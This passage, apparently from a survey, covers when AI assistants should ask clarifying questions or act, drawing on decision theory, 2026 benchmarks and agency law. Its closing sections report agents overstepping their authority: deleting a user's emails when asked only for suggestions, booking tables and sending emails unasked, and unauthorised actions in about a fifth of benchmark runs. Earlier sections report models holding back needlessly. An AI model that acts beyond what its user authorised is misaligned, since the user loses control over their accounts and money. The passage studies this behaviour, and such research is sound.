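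An assistant can also act first and let the user correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that earlier research on clarifying questions generally assumed that the conversation ended once the assistant acted, which excludes this option. Suppose the assistant archives the next issue of the newsletter and notifies the user, who can restore it at a cost of 3 units. If the assistant remembers the correction, the expected cost is 0.32 × 3, or about 1 unit, compared with 2 for asking, because the user has to respond only if the assistant was wrong.

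That comparison assumes the user sees the notice. A user who wants the newsletter but misses the notice could lose a year of issues, worth 1,560 units. If someone who misses the first notice misses all the later ones too, archiving first beats asking only if a user who wants the newsletter would catch the mistake at least 99.8 percent of the time.

### Uncertainty that doesn't affect the action

An assistant can be very unsure about a user and still know what to do. If a user wants less marketing mail, the assistant should archive a shoe advertisement whether the user's aim is to reduce clutter, save money or avoid reading at work, so it doesn't need to find out why. It would need to know the reason before archiving a paid newsletter.

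The action only has to be good enough in each case, not the best. If an assistant is booking a team dinner and doesn't know whether six or eight people are coming, a table for eight may be good enough either way.

Suppose an action is never worse than the best action by more than some amount *d*, whatever the truth about the user. Then no answer from the user can improve the result by more than *d*. If the burden of asking is greater than *d*, the assistant can take the action without asking or estimating any probabilities.

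Some systems instead ask the question with the highest *expected information gain*, meaning the one whose answer should reduce their uncertainty the most. If there is a 32 percent chance that the user still wants the newsletter, asking whether they do would yield about 0.9 bits of information. Asking whether they discovered it through a friend, a search, an article or an advertisement would yield 2 bits if the four answers are equally likely. But how they found the newsletter probably wouldn't affect what the assistant does with it, so the first question is more useful even though it yields less information.

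Howard began his 1966 paper with this distinction. Claude Shannon's information theory measures information using probabilities alone, so if losing all your money in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, learning of either gives you the same amount of information.

His main example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's own costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs exactly would add 1/96 to that profit, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain, or one extra bit at any given precision, but learning it is worth 27 times as much because the company can then win the contract by bidding just below it whenever that looks profitable.

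### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, an email assistant that worked inside Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

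Leaving out questions at first, Horvitz compares four outcomes, since the system either acts or doesn't and the user either wants the action or doesn't. The system should act when the probability that the user wants the action is greater than:

harm of an unwanted action ÷ (harm of an unwanted action + benefit of a wanted one)

For archiving the newsletter, the threshold is 30 ÷ 31, which is the earlier threshold restated as the probability that the user *doesn't* want the issue. The threshold also depends on the user's situation. It rises when the user is absorbed in other work, because interrupting them does more harm, and falls when they are in a rush, because failing to help is worse.

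Asking about an action the user doesn't want usually does less harm than taking it, but asking about one they do want is usually less helpful than taking it. This produces two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

The table applies this to a newsletter, under the assumptions that asking a question carries a penalty of 2 units, the user answers correctly and the assistant remembers the answer. Each percentage is the probability that the user wants the newsletter.

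| Issues still to come | Archive without asking | Ask | Keep without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 3.2% | Never | Above 3.2% |
| 3 | Below 2.2% | 2.2% to 33% | Above 33% |
| 12 | Below 0.6% | 0.6% to 83% | Above 83% |
| 52 | Below 0.13% | 0.13% to 96% | Above 96% |

Horvitz lists comparing costs and benefits among twelve design principles. Several of the others aim to make a question or a wrong guess less of a burden on the user. A system should time its offers to suit the user's attention, keep track of recent interactions, and let the user start or stop a service directly. LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages because people took longer to read them. If the user ignored a question, the system displayed an apology and withdrew the question.

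Another principle is to do less, but do it correctly, when the system is unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose. This was useful whichever day of that week the sender meant, so LookOut could avoid both asking a question and guessing wrong.

### Users with unusual tastes

An assistant usually has several details to fill in, and the user's answer about one can help it infer the others. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, May 2026) models how many questions a chatbot should ask before it produces something such as a travel itinerary or an email.

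In their model a user has *n* yes-or-no preferences. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each user departs from their group on each preference with some probability, the *noise rate*. The chatbot knows the sizes of the groups and the noise rate, but not which group the user belongs to. It asks about *k* preferences and guesses the rest, getting *B* of them wrong. The user's benefit is:

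benefit = *n* − *k* − *B*

A question therefore reduces the benefit by as much as a wrong guess does. Suppose there are ten preferences and the groups are equally large. A chatbot that asks nothing gets five preferences wrong on average, for a benefit of 5. If it asks about one preference and the noise rate is 10 percent, it gets about 1.6 of the other nine wrong, and the benefit rises to about 7.4. At a noise rate of one third, the benefit is back to 5, because the answer prevents only enough wrong guesses to offset the question. At higher noise rates, asking nothing is better than asking one question.

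When one group is much larger, maximising the average benefit in the model can mean leaving the minority with nothing. Suppose nine users in ten belong to the same group and the noise rate is zero. If the chatbot asks nothing, it gets everything right for the majority, who receive a benefit of 10, and everything wrong for the minority, who receive 0. With one question, it could identify each user's group and give everyone 9. The average is 9 either way, so a chatbot that maximised the average would have no reason to ask. With a slightly smaller minority, or a little noise, not asking would give the higher average.

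Park and colleagues therefore also consider measures of welfare that give more weight to badly served users. When the noise rate is low, some concern for inequality increases the best number of questions. But extreme concern for the worst-off reduces it to zero, because with any noise there may be a user for whom every guess is wrong. That user's benefit is *n* − *k* − (*n* − *k*) = 0, however many questions the chatbot asks.

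They also tested the idea on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The system had to identify each person's top two, and each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the best average result. The best number rose to nine with a stronger aversion to inequality, and it was best to ask about all ten when the aversion was stronger still.

The shoe buyer who wants her competitors' sale announcements is like the minority in this model. Her assistant serves only her, but a developer who sets one policy for everyone trades her interests against other users'. A policy of asking too few questions may look good on average while failing people like her.

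Park and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly stylised. It assumes that the chatbot has the exact distribution of preferences and that questions are equally burdensome for everyone. In practice, a user who is driving may find a question much more annoying than one who is at a desk.

### When the estimates are wrong

To decide whether to ask, an assistant has to estimate how likely each interpretation of the request is, how much harm each mistake would do, and how much of a burden the question would be. Dong and colleagues found that language models' probability estimates were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnosis. Their method applies the same penalty to every question, and they acknowledge that measuring the mental effort involved remains an open problem.

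Rough estimates are often good enough. With 52 issues to come, asking about the newsletter is right at any probability between 0.13 percent and 96 percent, so the decision is the same at 16 percent as at 32. At 32 percent, the question is still worth asking if the penalty for asking is 20 units instead of 2.

But that range seems too wide. In the worked example, a sender with no receipt had about a 0.4 percent chance of being wanted, and by this calculation the assistant should ask about it if it writes weekly. The invented inbox receives 960 marketing messages a month. If they all came from weekly senders, there would be about 220 senders and 220 questions. Each question is still worthwhile by this calculation, but few people would answer that many patiently. The mistake is to assume that the last question bothers the user no more than the first. An assistant could instead present the senders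 as one list and let the user tick the ones to keep, which would be much less annoying.

Users can also help set the cost of a question. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest pricing an annoyance by asking what the person would pay to avoid it, and the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues lets users specify the costs of questions. LookOut's users could set the values of the outcomes or choose the two thresholds directly.

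Horvitz notes that a simple confidence threshold, such as asking whenever the assistant is less than 90 percent sure, still implies some view of the benefits and harms, even if nobody has stated it. A 90 percent threshold would make the assistant ask about a single issue of the newsletter and pay the $500 invoice without asking, when it should do the reverse. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that statisticians regarded .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe" instead of considering the consequences of each mistake.

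### Careless answers and leading questions

People sometimes tap the wrong button or answer without reading. If this user answers wrongly 5 percent of the time, the value of asking about the newsletter drops from about 35 units a year to about 9. If they answer wrongly more than about 6.6 percent of the time, the answer is worth nothing, because even after a "no", the user would still be likely enough to want the newsletter that the assistant should keep it.

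Making mistakes easy to undo also helps. If wrongly archiving an issue loses 3 units instead of 30, the answer is still worth about 31 units a year at the same 5 percent error rate. The assistant can then reasonably do what the user said, which is probably also what the user expects.

A user may also not know the answer, in which case Park and colleagues suggest asking about something more concrete. Someone who wants help with an email may struggle to say how polite it should be, but can say whether it should open with a greeting. Similarly, a question about one recent issue of the newsletter might be easier to answer than one about the whole subscription. Concrete questions help when the user has a preference but finds it hard to describe. If they have no settled preference, their answer may be a poor guide to what they will want later.

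The formula also assumes that the preference exists before anyone asks, which isn't always true, as with the bets discussed earlier. In a paper in Howard and Matheson's collection, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people chose differently between the same two responses to a disease outbreak depending on whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or as deaths.

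An assistant can reduce this effect by naming both options and giving the facts relevant to each. It could also ask again later in different words, though the user would then have to answer another question. If the answers differ, the assistant's record of the user's preference is less reliable than it seemed after a single "no".

### Looking one question ahead

Planning a whole conversation takes too much computation, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both evaluate one question at a time, assuming the assistant will act once it has the answer. This can undervalue questions that are useful only in combination.

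Suppose a user says, "Send the contract to Sam." The user knows two people called Sam and the contract has two versions, with all four combinations equally likely. Getting either one wrong, or both, does 30 units of harm, and leaving the task undone does 10. Without asking, the assistant should leave the task undone, because sending has an expected loss of 22.5. If it learns only which Sam the user means, or only which version to send, sending still has an expected loss of 15, so it should still do nothing.

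Each answer is therefore worth nothing by itself, so an assistant that looks only one question ahead won't ask either question. Yet both answers together would save 10 units and cost only 4. The effect is smaller in Howard's bidding example, where knowing both the company's costs and the lowest rival bid adds 29/96 to the expected profit, while the separate gains add up to 28/96.

The effect also appeared in the sushi data. On average, people were no better off after one or two questions than after none. The benefit appeared only with the third question and was greatest with the fourth, so a system that considered one question at a time would not have asked any.

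Looking two or three questions ahead would help, but the number of possible conversations grows quickly with each step. In the contract example, the assistant can avoid this search by asking "Which Sam, and which version?" as a single question. Its answer is worth the full 10 units, so even an assistant that looks only one question ahead would ask it.

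## How well AI models choose between asking and acting

Language models normally choose between asking and acting out of habits learned in training, not by calculating the value of a question. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested how good those choices are, and their results seem to conflict. In puzzles with exact answers, the best models mostly went wrong by holding back when they could have acted, whereas models doing simulated office work mostly went wrong by acting when they should have stopped.

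### Puzzles with a provable answer

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested models on 4,320 puzzles small enough for a program to check every possibility. In one puzzle, four residents have to choose one of four apartments, and the rule is to pick the apartment whose worst ranking from any resident is highest. With complete rankings, apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it below third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice.

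The puzzle then omits one comparison. If the missing comparison is whether the first resident prefers apartment 1 or apartment 3, apartment 1 wins either way, so the model should choose it. If it is whether that resident prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2, the winner depends on the answer, so the model should ask. A model that asks whenever information is missing gets only the second version of this matched pair right.

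Other pairs leave out the rule for combining the residents' rankings, and that rule again matters in only one version. A third kind of pair leaves nothing out, but in one version no apartment satisfies the limits on rent and commuting time. Asking about preferences couldn't help in that version, so the model has to propose the smallest permitted change to a limit. Similar puzzles involve scheduling meetings, sharing out objects and matching two groups of people.

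OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of the four models. It got 92.57 percent of decisions right, and got both decisions right in 85.56 percent of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in the half of the puzzles where it already had enough information to act. It was wrong in 14 percent of those puzzles and in less than 1 percent of the ones that needed a question or a changed limit. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors in puzzles where it could have acted.

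The published counts suggest that Astra's errors come not only from asking too much. Only 49 of its 303 errors came in puzzles where a missing preference didn't matter, and it got only about 7 percent of those puzzles wrong. Another 123 came where a missing rule didn't matter, and 131 came where nothing was missing and a solution existed. Uncertainty about what the residents wanted can't explain those 131 errors. More likely, the model failed to find the solution and concluded that there wasn't one.

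The puzzles also use a stricter standard than the weighing of pros and cons described earlier. A model is expected to ask whenever no single action is right in every case, even if the exceptions are unlikely and a mistake would do little harm. By that standard, an inbox assistant would have to ask before archiving almost anything. A high score shows that a model can tell whether missing information affects the answer, but not that it can judge when a question is worth the user's time.

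### How the required format changed decisions

Li and colleagues also gave models 2,160 of the puzzles under three sets of instructions, keeping the facts of each puzzle the same. The first set used the original wording. The second specified what an answer had to contain, including the permitted decisions. A question about preferences had to state whose preference it concerned and which two options to compare. The third set added a request for evidence, such as the best action under each possible ranking.

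| Instructions to GPT-6 Astra | Decisions right | Pairs right | Decision and content both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.59% | 85.74% | 50.79% |
| Required content spelled out | 94.58% | 89.17% | 94.40% |
| Required content and evidence | 97.59% | 95.19% | 97.45% |

Much of the improvement in the last column comes from Astra recording its choices in the right field rather than making better ones. Under the original wording, when Astra proposed changing a limit, it never put the resulting choice in the field that the checking program read, and the instructions hadn't consistently told it to.

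The new wording improved Astra's decisions and didn't just repair garbled output, since the checking program could read every answer under all three sets of instructions. Filling in the required fields probably made the model work out whether a question was necessary. To name the two options a question is about, it has to find a comparison that matters. Writing down the best apartment under each ranking shows whether they are the same.

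The effect was larger in a second set of 540 pairs, designed so that certain surface features couldn't reveal which puzzle needed a question. Spelling out the required content raised Astra's share of correct pairs from 76.67 to 98.33 percent. On pairs with a missing preference, that share rose from 43.89 to 97.78 percent. Claude and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved overall.

The new wording didn't help everywhere. In the first comparison, spelling out the content slightly lowered Astra's accuracy on puzzles about limits, from 91.39 to 89.72 percent, but the request for evidence raised it again. Adding a reminder about when to intervene made little difference once the instructions were explicit. Having an assistant write down what it would do under each reading of a request might therefore reduce needless questions more than telling it to ask sparingly.

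### Agents that carry on when they should stop

In the puzzles, the model only has to name a decision. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents that could use software tools to send email, manage files or book travel in 42 simulated environments. It used 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is complete and consistent, and the other has a single change that should make the agent stop, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a tool that fails.

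To pass the altered task, an agent has to refuse or ask for clarification without first taking the action it should have held back. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25 percent of them right.

The 17 models got 45.7 percent of pairs right on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent. They passed 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1 percent of those where they should have stopped. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at stopping than at acting. On average, the models got about 51 percent of pairs right when the request lacked a detail and 39 percent when it was ambiguous, the two problems that a clarifying question would most obviously solve.

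In the altered tasks, the models refused or asked about as often when the task would change something (63 percent) as when it only called for information (62 percent). An agent that weighed the consequences would be more cautious about sending money than about writing a summary. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When a problem became apparent only during the work, 74 percent of the failures happened after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent.

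Liu and colleagues count a refusal and a clarifying question as equally correct, so the 59.1 percent doesn't show how often the models asked. Refusing would prevent the mistake for the user with two contacts called Sam, but it would leave them with more work than a question would.

### How late a question can come

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models 100 sessions each of simulated office work, with information missing from the instructions and a tool for asking the user about it. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43 percent of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50 percent for Claude.

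The paper describes GPT-5.2 as over-asking. This label is odd because the model asked no questions in nearly half of its sessions, although some of the tasks could succeed without the missing information. The questions it did ask achieved little. It completed 3 percent of its sessions successfully, compared with Claude's 11 percent, but other differences between the models could explain the gap.

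A separate experiment measured how much less an answer helps when it arrives late. The researchers removed one piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions, stopped the agent from asking, and supplied the missing information at a fixed point in the work. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Known from the start | Supplied at 10% | Supplied at 50% | Supplied at 90% | Never supplied |
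|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, coding tasks | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, coding tasks | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, which took only 6 to 20 actions, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through was little better than never learning it. By then the agent had usually committed to an approach. The value of learning a missing input, such as which data source to use, declined more gradually. If a user says "Cancel the subscriptions I don't use", an assistant should therefore find out whether the aim is to save money before it starts cancelling.

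Gulati and colleagues state that an answer supplied after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. But in their coding tasks, even an answer supplied 90 percent of the way through beat no answer by 12 to 25 percentage points, depending on what was missing. The clearest support for their statement is the fall from 33 to 25 percent for missing inputs in the tool-use tasks. That comparison covers 28 combinations of task and model, so the difference is about two combinations.

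### Why the results seem to conflict

The puzzles and the office tasks tested mostly different models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro took both and erred in opposite directions. In the puzzles, it held back in 11.3 percent of the cases where it could have acted and failed to intervene in 5.5 percent of the cases where it needed to. In *AgentAbstain*, it failed 9.5 percent of the tasks it should have carried out and 34.6 percent of those it should have stopped. Because the same model took both tests, the difference must come at least partly from the tests themselves.

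One difference between the puzzles and mailbox work is the format. Each puzzle states which comparison is unknown and lists asking as a permitted answer, and half of the puzzles need some intervention. An agent working through a mailbox has to notice that information is missing and think of asking for it while doing another task. In the puzzle experiments, smaller format changes than this affected the models' decisions.

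Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence for this explanation in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They gave agents simulated customer-service tasks with vague requests and added a second model, a *clarifier*, whose only job was to look at each tool result and decide whether to ask the user something. An untrained clarifier, Qwen3-8B, asked 2.6 questions per task on average. The agents then completed 23.0 percent of tasks, slightly fewer than the 23.6 percent they completed with no questions. So a model whose job is to consider asking can also ask too much in open tasks. But having the option to ask isn't enough to make a model use it, because Gemini 3 Flash had a tool for asking questions and never did.

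Training that rewards immediate answers could explain why agents ask too little in open tasks. Developers often train models on ratings of single replies, and raters may find a reply that answers right away more helpful than one that only asks a question. This doesn't explain why models hold back from answering in puzzles, unless the puzzle format overrides the habit of answering immediately.

The evidence about training is also indirect, since none of these studies examined how the commercial models were trained. Liu and colleagues did compare successive models from the same developers. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping. This suggests that a model's judgment about when to stop depends on developers' choices and doesn't improve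 with greater ability alone.

More reasoning doesn't make models more likely to ask for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort and found that it rarely asked for clarification at any level above "low". Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers think the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, without checking whether they have understood the question.

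Simulated users can't explain the conflict between the puzzles and *AgentAbstain*, because neither comparison depends on a user's reply, but they do affect estimates of how much asking helps. A simulated user answers at once and knows what it wants. It also never tires of questions, which makes asking look like less of a burden than it is. It may be harder to please than a person, too, which would make clarification look more valuable than it is. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulated user agreed with human annotators on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations, but the annotators would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected.

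Format is the best-supported of these explanations, because researchers changed it while keeping the tasks the same. Training plausibly explains why models ask too little in open tasks, but nobody has isolated its effect in the same way.

### Calculating the value of a question

If models' habits are unreliable, a developer can make the system calculate instead. The system that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, called REVOIR, does this with the weighted list of possible intentions described earlier, and a language model supplies the estimates. At each turn, it takes these steps:

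1. It updates the list and the weights.
2. It drafts an answer or plan and scores it against each possible meaning, to estimate the value of acting now.
3. It drafts several questions and simulates how a user with each meaning would reply.
4. For each simulated reply, it revises the weights, drafts the answer it would then give and scores that answer.
5. It subtracts the cost of the question to the user and asks the best question only if the result is better than acting now.

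If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR also simulates the correction and counts its value in favour of acting.

One test used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. The other used a simulated household where an agent had to prepare meals for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 58.8 percent of the preferences of users whose profiles it had seen as examples, and 56.0 percent for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Without any example profiles, REVOIR did about as well as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

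These users were also simulated, and both REVOIR and the fine-tuned model were based on Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. Even the best result left more than 40 percent of the preferences unmet.

REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct it. In one version of the question-answering test, it asked 5.6 questions on average when its first answer was final. When the user could reply to a wrong answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. For the other methods in that comparison, the total number of questions and corrections rose when corrections were allowed, because those methods did not account for a correction taking the place of a question.

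Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question without asking which version of the film the user meant, by listing the actor in each one. With answers like this, it outscored every method that asked questions, though the scoring didn't penalize length. An assistant can sometimes cover every interpretation when the user wants information, but not when it has to choose a single action, such as sending one version of a contract to one of the two Sams.

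Dong and colleagues tested a similar calculation in four settings: guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, recommending a flight and shopping online from a vague description. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. They compared the calculation with simpler methods, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold, which they tuned separately for each setting. The calculation needed no tuning and matched or beat the best simpler method in 18 of 20 conditions.

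The method did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In the combined animal and medical task, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. With accurate estimates, the method shouldn't on average do worse than never asking, so it must have overestimated what some answers were worth. An assistant that makes the same mistake would bother its busiest users the most, because questions are a bigger burden for them.

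### Training models to ask

A calculation like REVOIR's takes many calls to a language model for each decision. A developer can instead train a model to ask good questions without this calculation. This is difficult because a question has no value until the user has answered it and the assistant has used the answer, so the developer has to reward the question for its effect on later turns.

Andukuri and colleagues introduced an early method, STaR-GATE, in 2024. A model questions a simulated user who has a hidden profile, while another copy that can see the profile writes an ideal response. The method keeps the conversations that make the ideal response most probable, trains the model on them and repeats the process. After two rounds, the trained model's responses were preferred to the original model's on 72 percent of tasks.

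Zhang, Knox and Choi applied the same principle to ratings. Annotators usually compare two replies based only on the conversation so far, which favours a confident guess. The researchers instead simulated how users with different intentions would answer a clarifying question, then judged the final responses. A clarifying question could then be rated higher if it led to better responses, though a direct answer could still win when the request was clear.

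CollabLLM (Wu et al., 2025) extended this to longer conversations. It scores a reply by simulating several ways the conversation could continue, counting the user's effort as well as the result. Unlike most work in this area, it included a study with real people. The 201 participants reported greater satisfaction and spent less time on their tasks.

Later results for trained models are mixed. REVOIR outperformed a model trained with STaR-GATE in the household test, as well as the fine-tuned model that satisfied 44 percent of preferences, although it had no training for the task. But training can work well with a suitable reward, as Deng and colleagues found with their clarifier. They rewarded each question by how much the exchange raised the probability that the model assigned to the user's true goal:

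reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)] ÷ *L*

*L*, the length of the goal's description, keeps long goals from earning larger rewards. Not asking earns zero, and a question that only adds clutter can earn a negative reward by lowering the probability of the true goal. During training, the simulated user revealed information only in response to specific, relevant questions, because volunteering everything would have rewarded vague questions.

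This reward made the clarifier more selective, although, like other measures of information gain, it could favour questions that don't affect the task. A trained model with 1.7 billion parameters asked 1.2 questions per task, less than half as many as the untrained Qwen3-8B. Average success across five agents rose from 23.6 percent without questions to 27.3 percent with the trained model's questions.

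Deng and colleagues also trained a clarifier with a different reward, a language model's rating of each question's quality. It did as well as the original clarifier on retail tasks like those in its training. On airline tasks, which it hadn't trained on, the success rate was 8.0 percent, compared with 14.3 percent with no questions and 17.3 percent with the original reward. These figures are rough because there were only 50 airline tasks, but they suggest that a question can be rated highly and still not help.

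Even a perfect clarifier would have helped the weakest agents only slightly. Qwen3-8B completed 15.4 percent of tasks without questions, 17.8 percent with the trained clarifier and 18 percent when it received the user's full goal at the start. The trained clarifier provided nearly all the benefit of knowing the goal, but the agent still failed more than 80 percent of tasks.

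## Knowing what a user wants and having permission to act

An assistant can learn what a user wants by asking a clarifying question, but knowing this does not by itself give it permission to act. *Permission* is what the user has allowed the assistant to do, as distinct from what the user would like to happen.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user called Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived some threads and deleted a few emails without asking. Emily checks the mailbox at once and finds that the archived threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions.

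Suppose Emily would have picked the same messages to delete. By the earlier measure of harm, which counts lost issues and leftover advertisements, the agent only helped her. But she asked for suggestions so that she could decide, and she learned that the deletions were harmless only by checking afterwards. If one had been a mistake, the agent would still have made it before she could stop it.

A user can also allow something they won't like. Someone who tells an assistant to archive everything from shops has given it permission to archive the announcement of a coat sale they have been waiting for. Better evidence about the user's preferences would help in this case, but it would not have helped Emily's agent, which was already right about which messages she didn't need.

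Permission works better as a limit on what an agent may do than as one more preference for it to weigh. Emily's wish to make the decision herself may be a preference like any other, and an agent that gave it proper weight might have left her mail alone. But this leaves the weighing to the agent. If it is confident enough in its choice of messages, it will conclude that the time saved outweighs her wish to decide, even though that choice is what she wanted to check.

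### What an instruction authorises in agency law

Courts have long had to decide what a person acting for someone else was allowed to do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which summarises US law on the subject, defines agency as a relationship in which an agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. According to Kleinberger (2011), a computer program cannot be an agent in this legal sense, so the rules apply to an AI assistant only by analogy.

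Under section 2.01, an agent has *actual authority* to act if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to do so. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook reprints, this authority covers actions that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, as well as acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives when deciding how to act.

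An agent has some room to act on a user's unstated wishes. In Open Casebook's example, a car owner who asks a mechanic to repair the brakes doesn't have to authorise each step, but the request wouldn't allow the mechanic to open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes an agent arranging a shipment under a price limit. The Postal Service would charge $75, but the mail has had problems lately, so the agent picks UPS at a price still within the limit. A court would probably consider that choice reasonable and therefore authorised.

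Incidental authority can extend further than a principal expects. *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2018) discusses *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*, in which the court held that an agreement printed on shingle packaging bound the homeowners whose roofers had ordered and opened the shingles. Similarly, an assistant that signs its user up for a service may accept terms that the user never sees.

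The law distinguishes wants from permission, even though it tells agents to work out what the principal wishes. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the *Restatement*'s requirement that an agent infer "what the principal desires to be done", and adds that this can sometimes mean departing from explicit instructions. But the relevant wish is that the *agent should act*, and the agent's belief about it has to rest on what the principal has communicated. Emily may well want the promotions gone, but by asking for suggestions, she indicated that she didn't want the agent to remove them yet, and it could make suggestions without deleting anything.

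Section 2.02 also covers users who mean something unusual by their words. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent should read the word as a reasonable person in the same position would. Suppose the shoe buyer asks her assistant to clear out the marketing mail. If the assistant knows that she reads competitors' sale announcements for work, it has no authority to archive them. If nothing has suggested this, it has that authority, even though she will be annoyed.

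The need for consent has a narrow exception. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes *agency of necessity*, which can arise without the principal's agreement. An assistant might claim something similar if an airline was about to release the user's seat and nobody could reach the user. The exception would not cover Emily's promotions, because they could have waited.

Emily could also approve the deletions afterwards. Lawyers call this *ratification*, and it gives an act the same effect as if the principal had authorised it beforehand. She would not need to ratify the deletions if her original request had covered them.

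Other unauthorised acts turn out worse. In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) reports that the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. Booking is a natural next step, and Yeh may have wanted a table, but Instinct didn't need to book one to find openings. Another investor, Katie Jacobs Stanton, said that Instinct had sent an innocuous email on her behalf without asking her.

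Human agents who exceed their authority can be liable for what they do, which gives them a reason to be careful. A program has no money to lose, so liability doesn't give it the same reason. Vogel, who runs the AI governance organisation EqualAI, wants companies to decide in advance who investigates an assistant's unauthorised acts and how to compensate users. She also wants permissions to be specific, so that permission to read an inbox doesn't include permission to send email from it.

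### How often agents go beyond what they were asked to do

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents exceed their authority, whether or not this does any other harm. They collected 44 real cases from sources such as online forums, news reports and research papers. For each case they recorded the instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions were unauthorised. They then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks.

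The pressure to overstep might come from a vague request, an old instruction that no longer applies, or an unauthorised shortcut that takes fewer steps than the permitted route. Some tasks include malicious pressure, such as a forged approval. The simulated environment doesn't block unauthorised actions, because being able to delete a file isn't the same as having permission to delete it. The agent can always finish the task without overstepping, and it can contact a simulated user at any time.

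Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2 percent of them. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

| Comparison | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
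| Overstepping does direct harm / does none | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Malicious pressure / ordinary pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

More reasoning made almost no difference overall to how often agents overstepped. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 percent, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2 to 19.6 percent. The agents completed 92.2 percent of their tasks, but they overstepped in 19.1 percent of those completed runs.

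The difference between harmful and harmless overstepping is small enough to be due to chance. An agent that weighed consequences well should have been noticeably more careful when an unauthorised action would also lose money or expose private data. The agents in *AgentAbstain* showed a similar weakness, since they stopped about as often when a task only required information as when it would change something.

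Agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the user, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. This association doesn't show that asking prevented overstepping. A task with an obvious boundary might lead an agent both to ask and to stay within it. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and asked the user a question, it asked only after overstepping.

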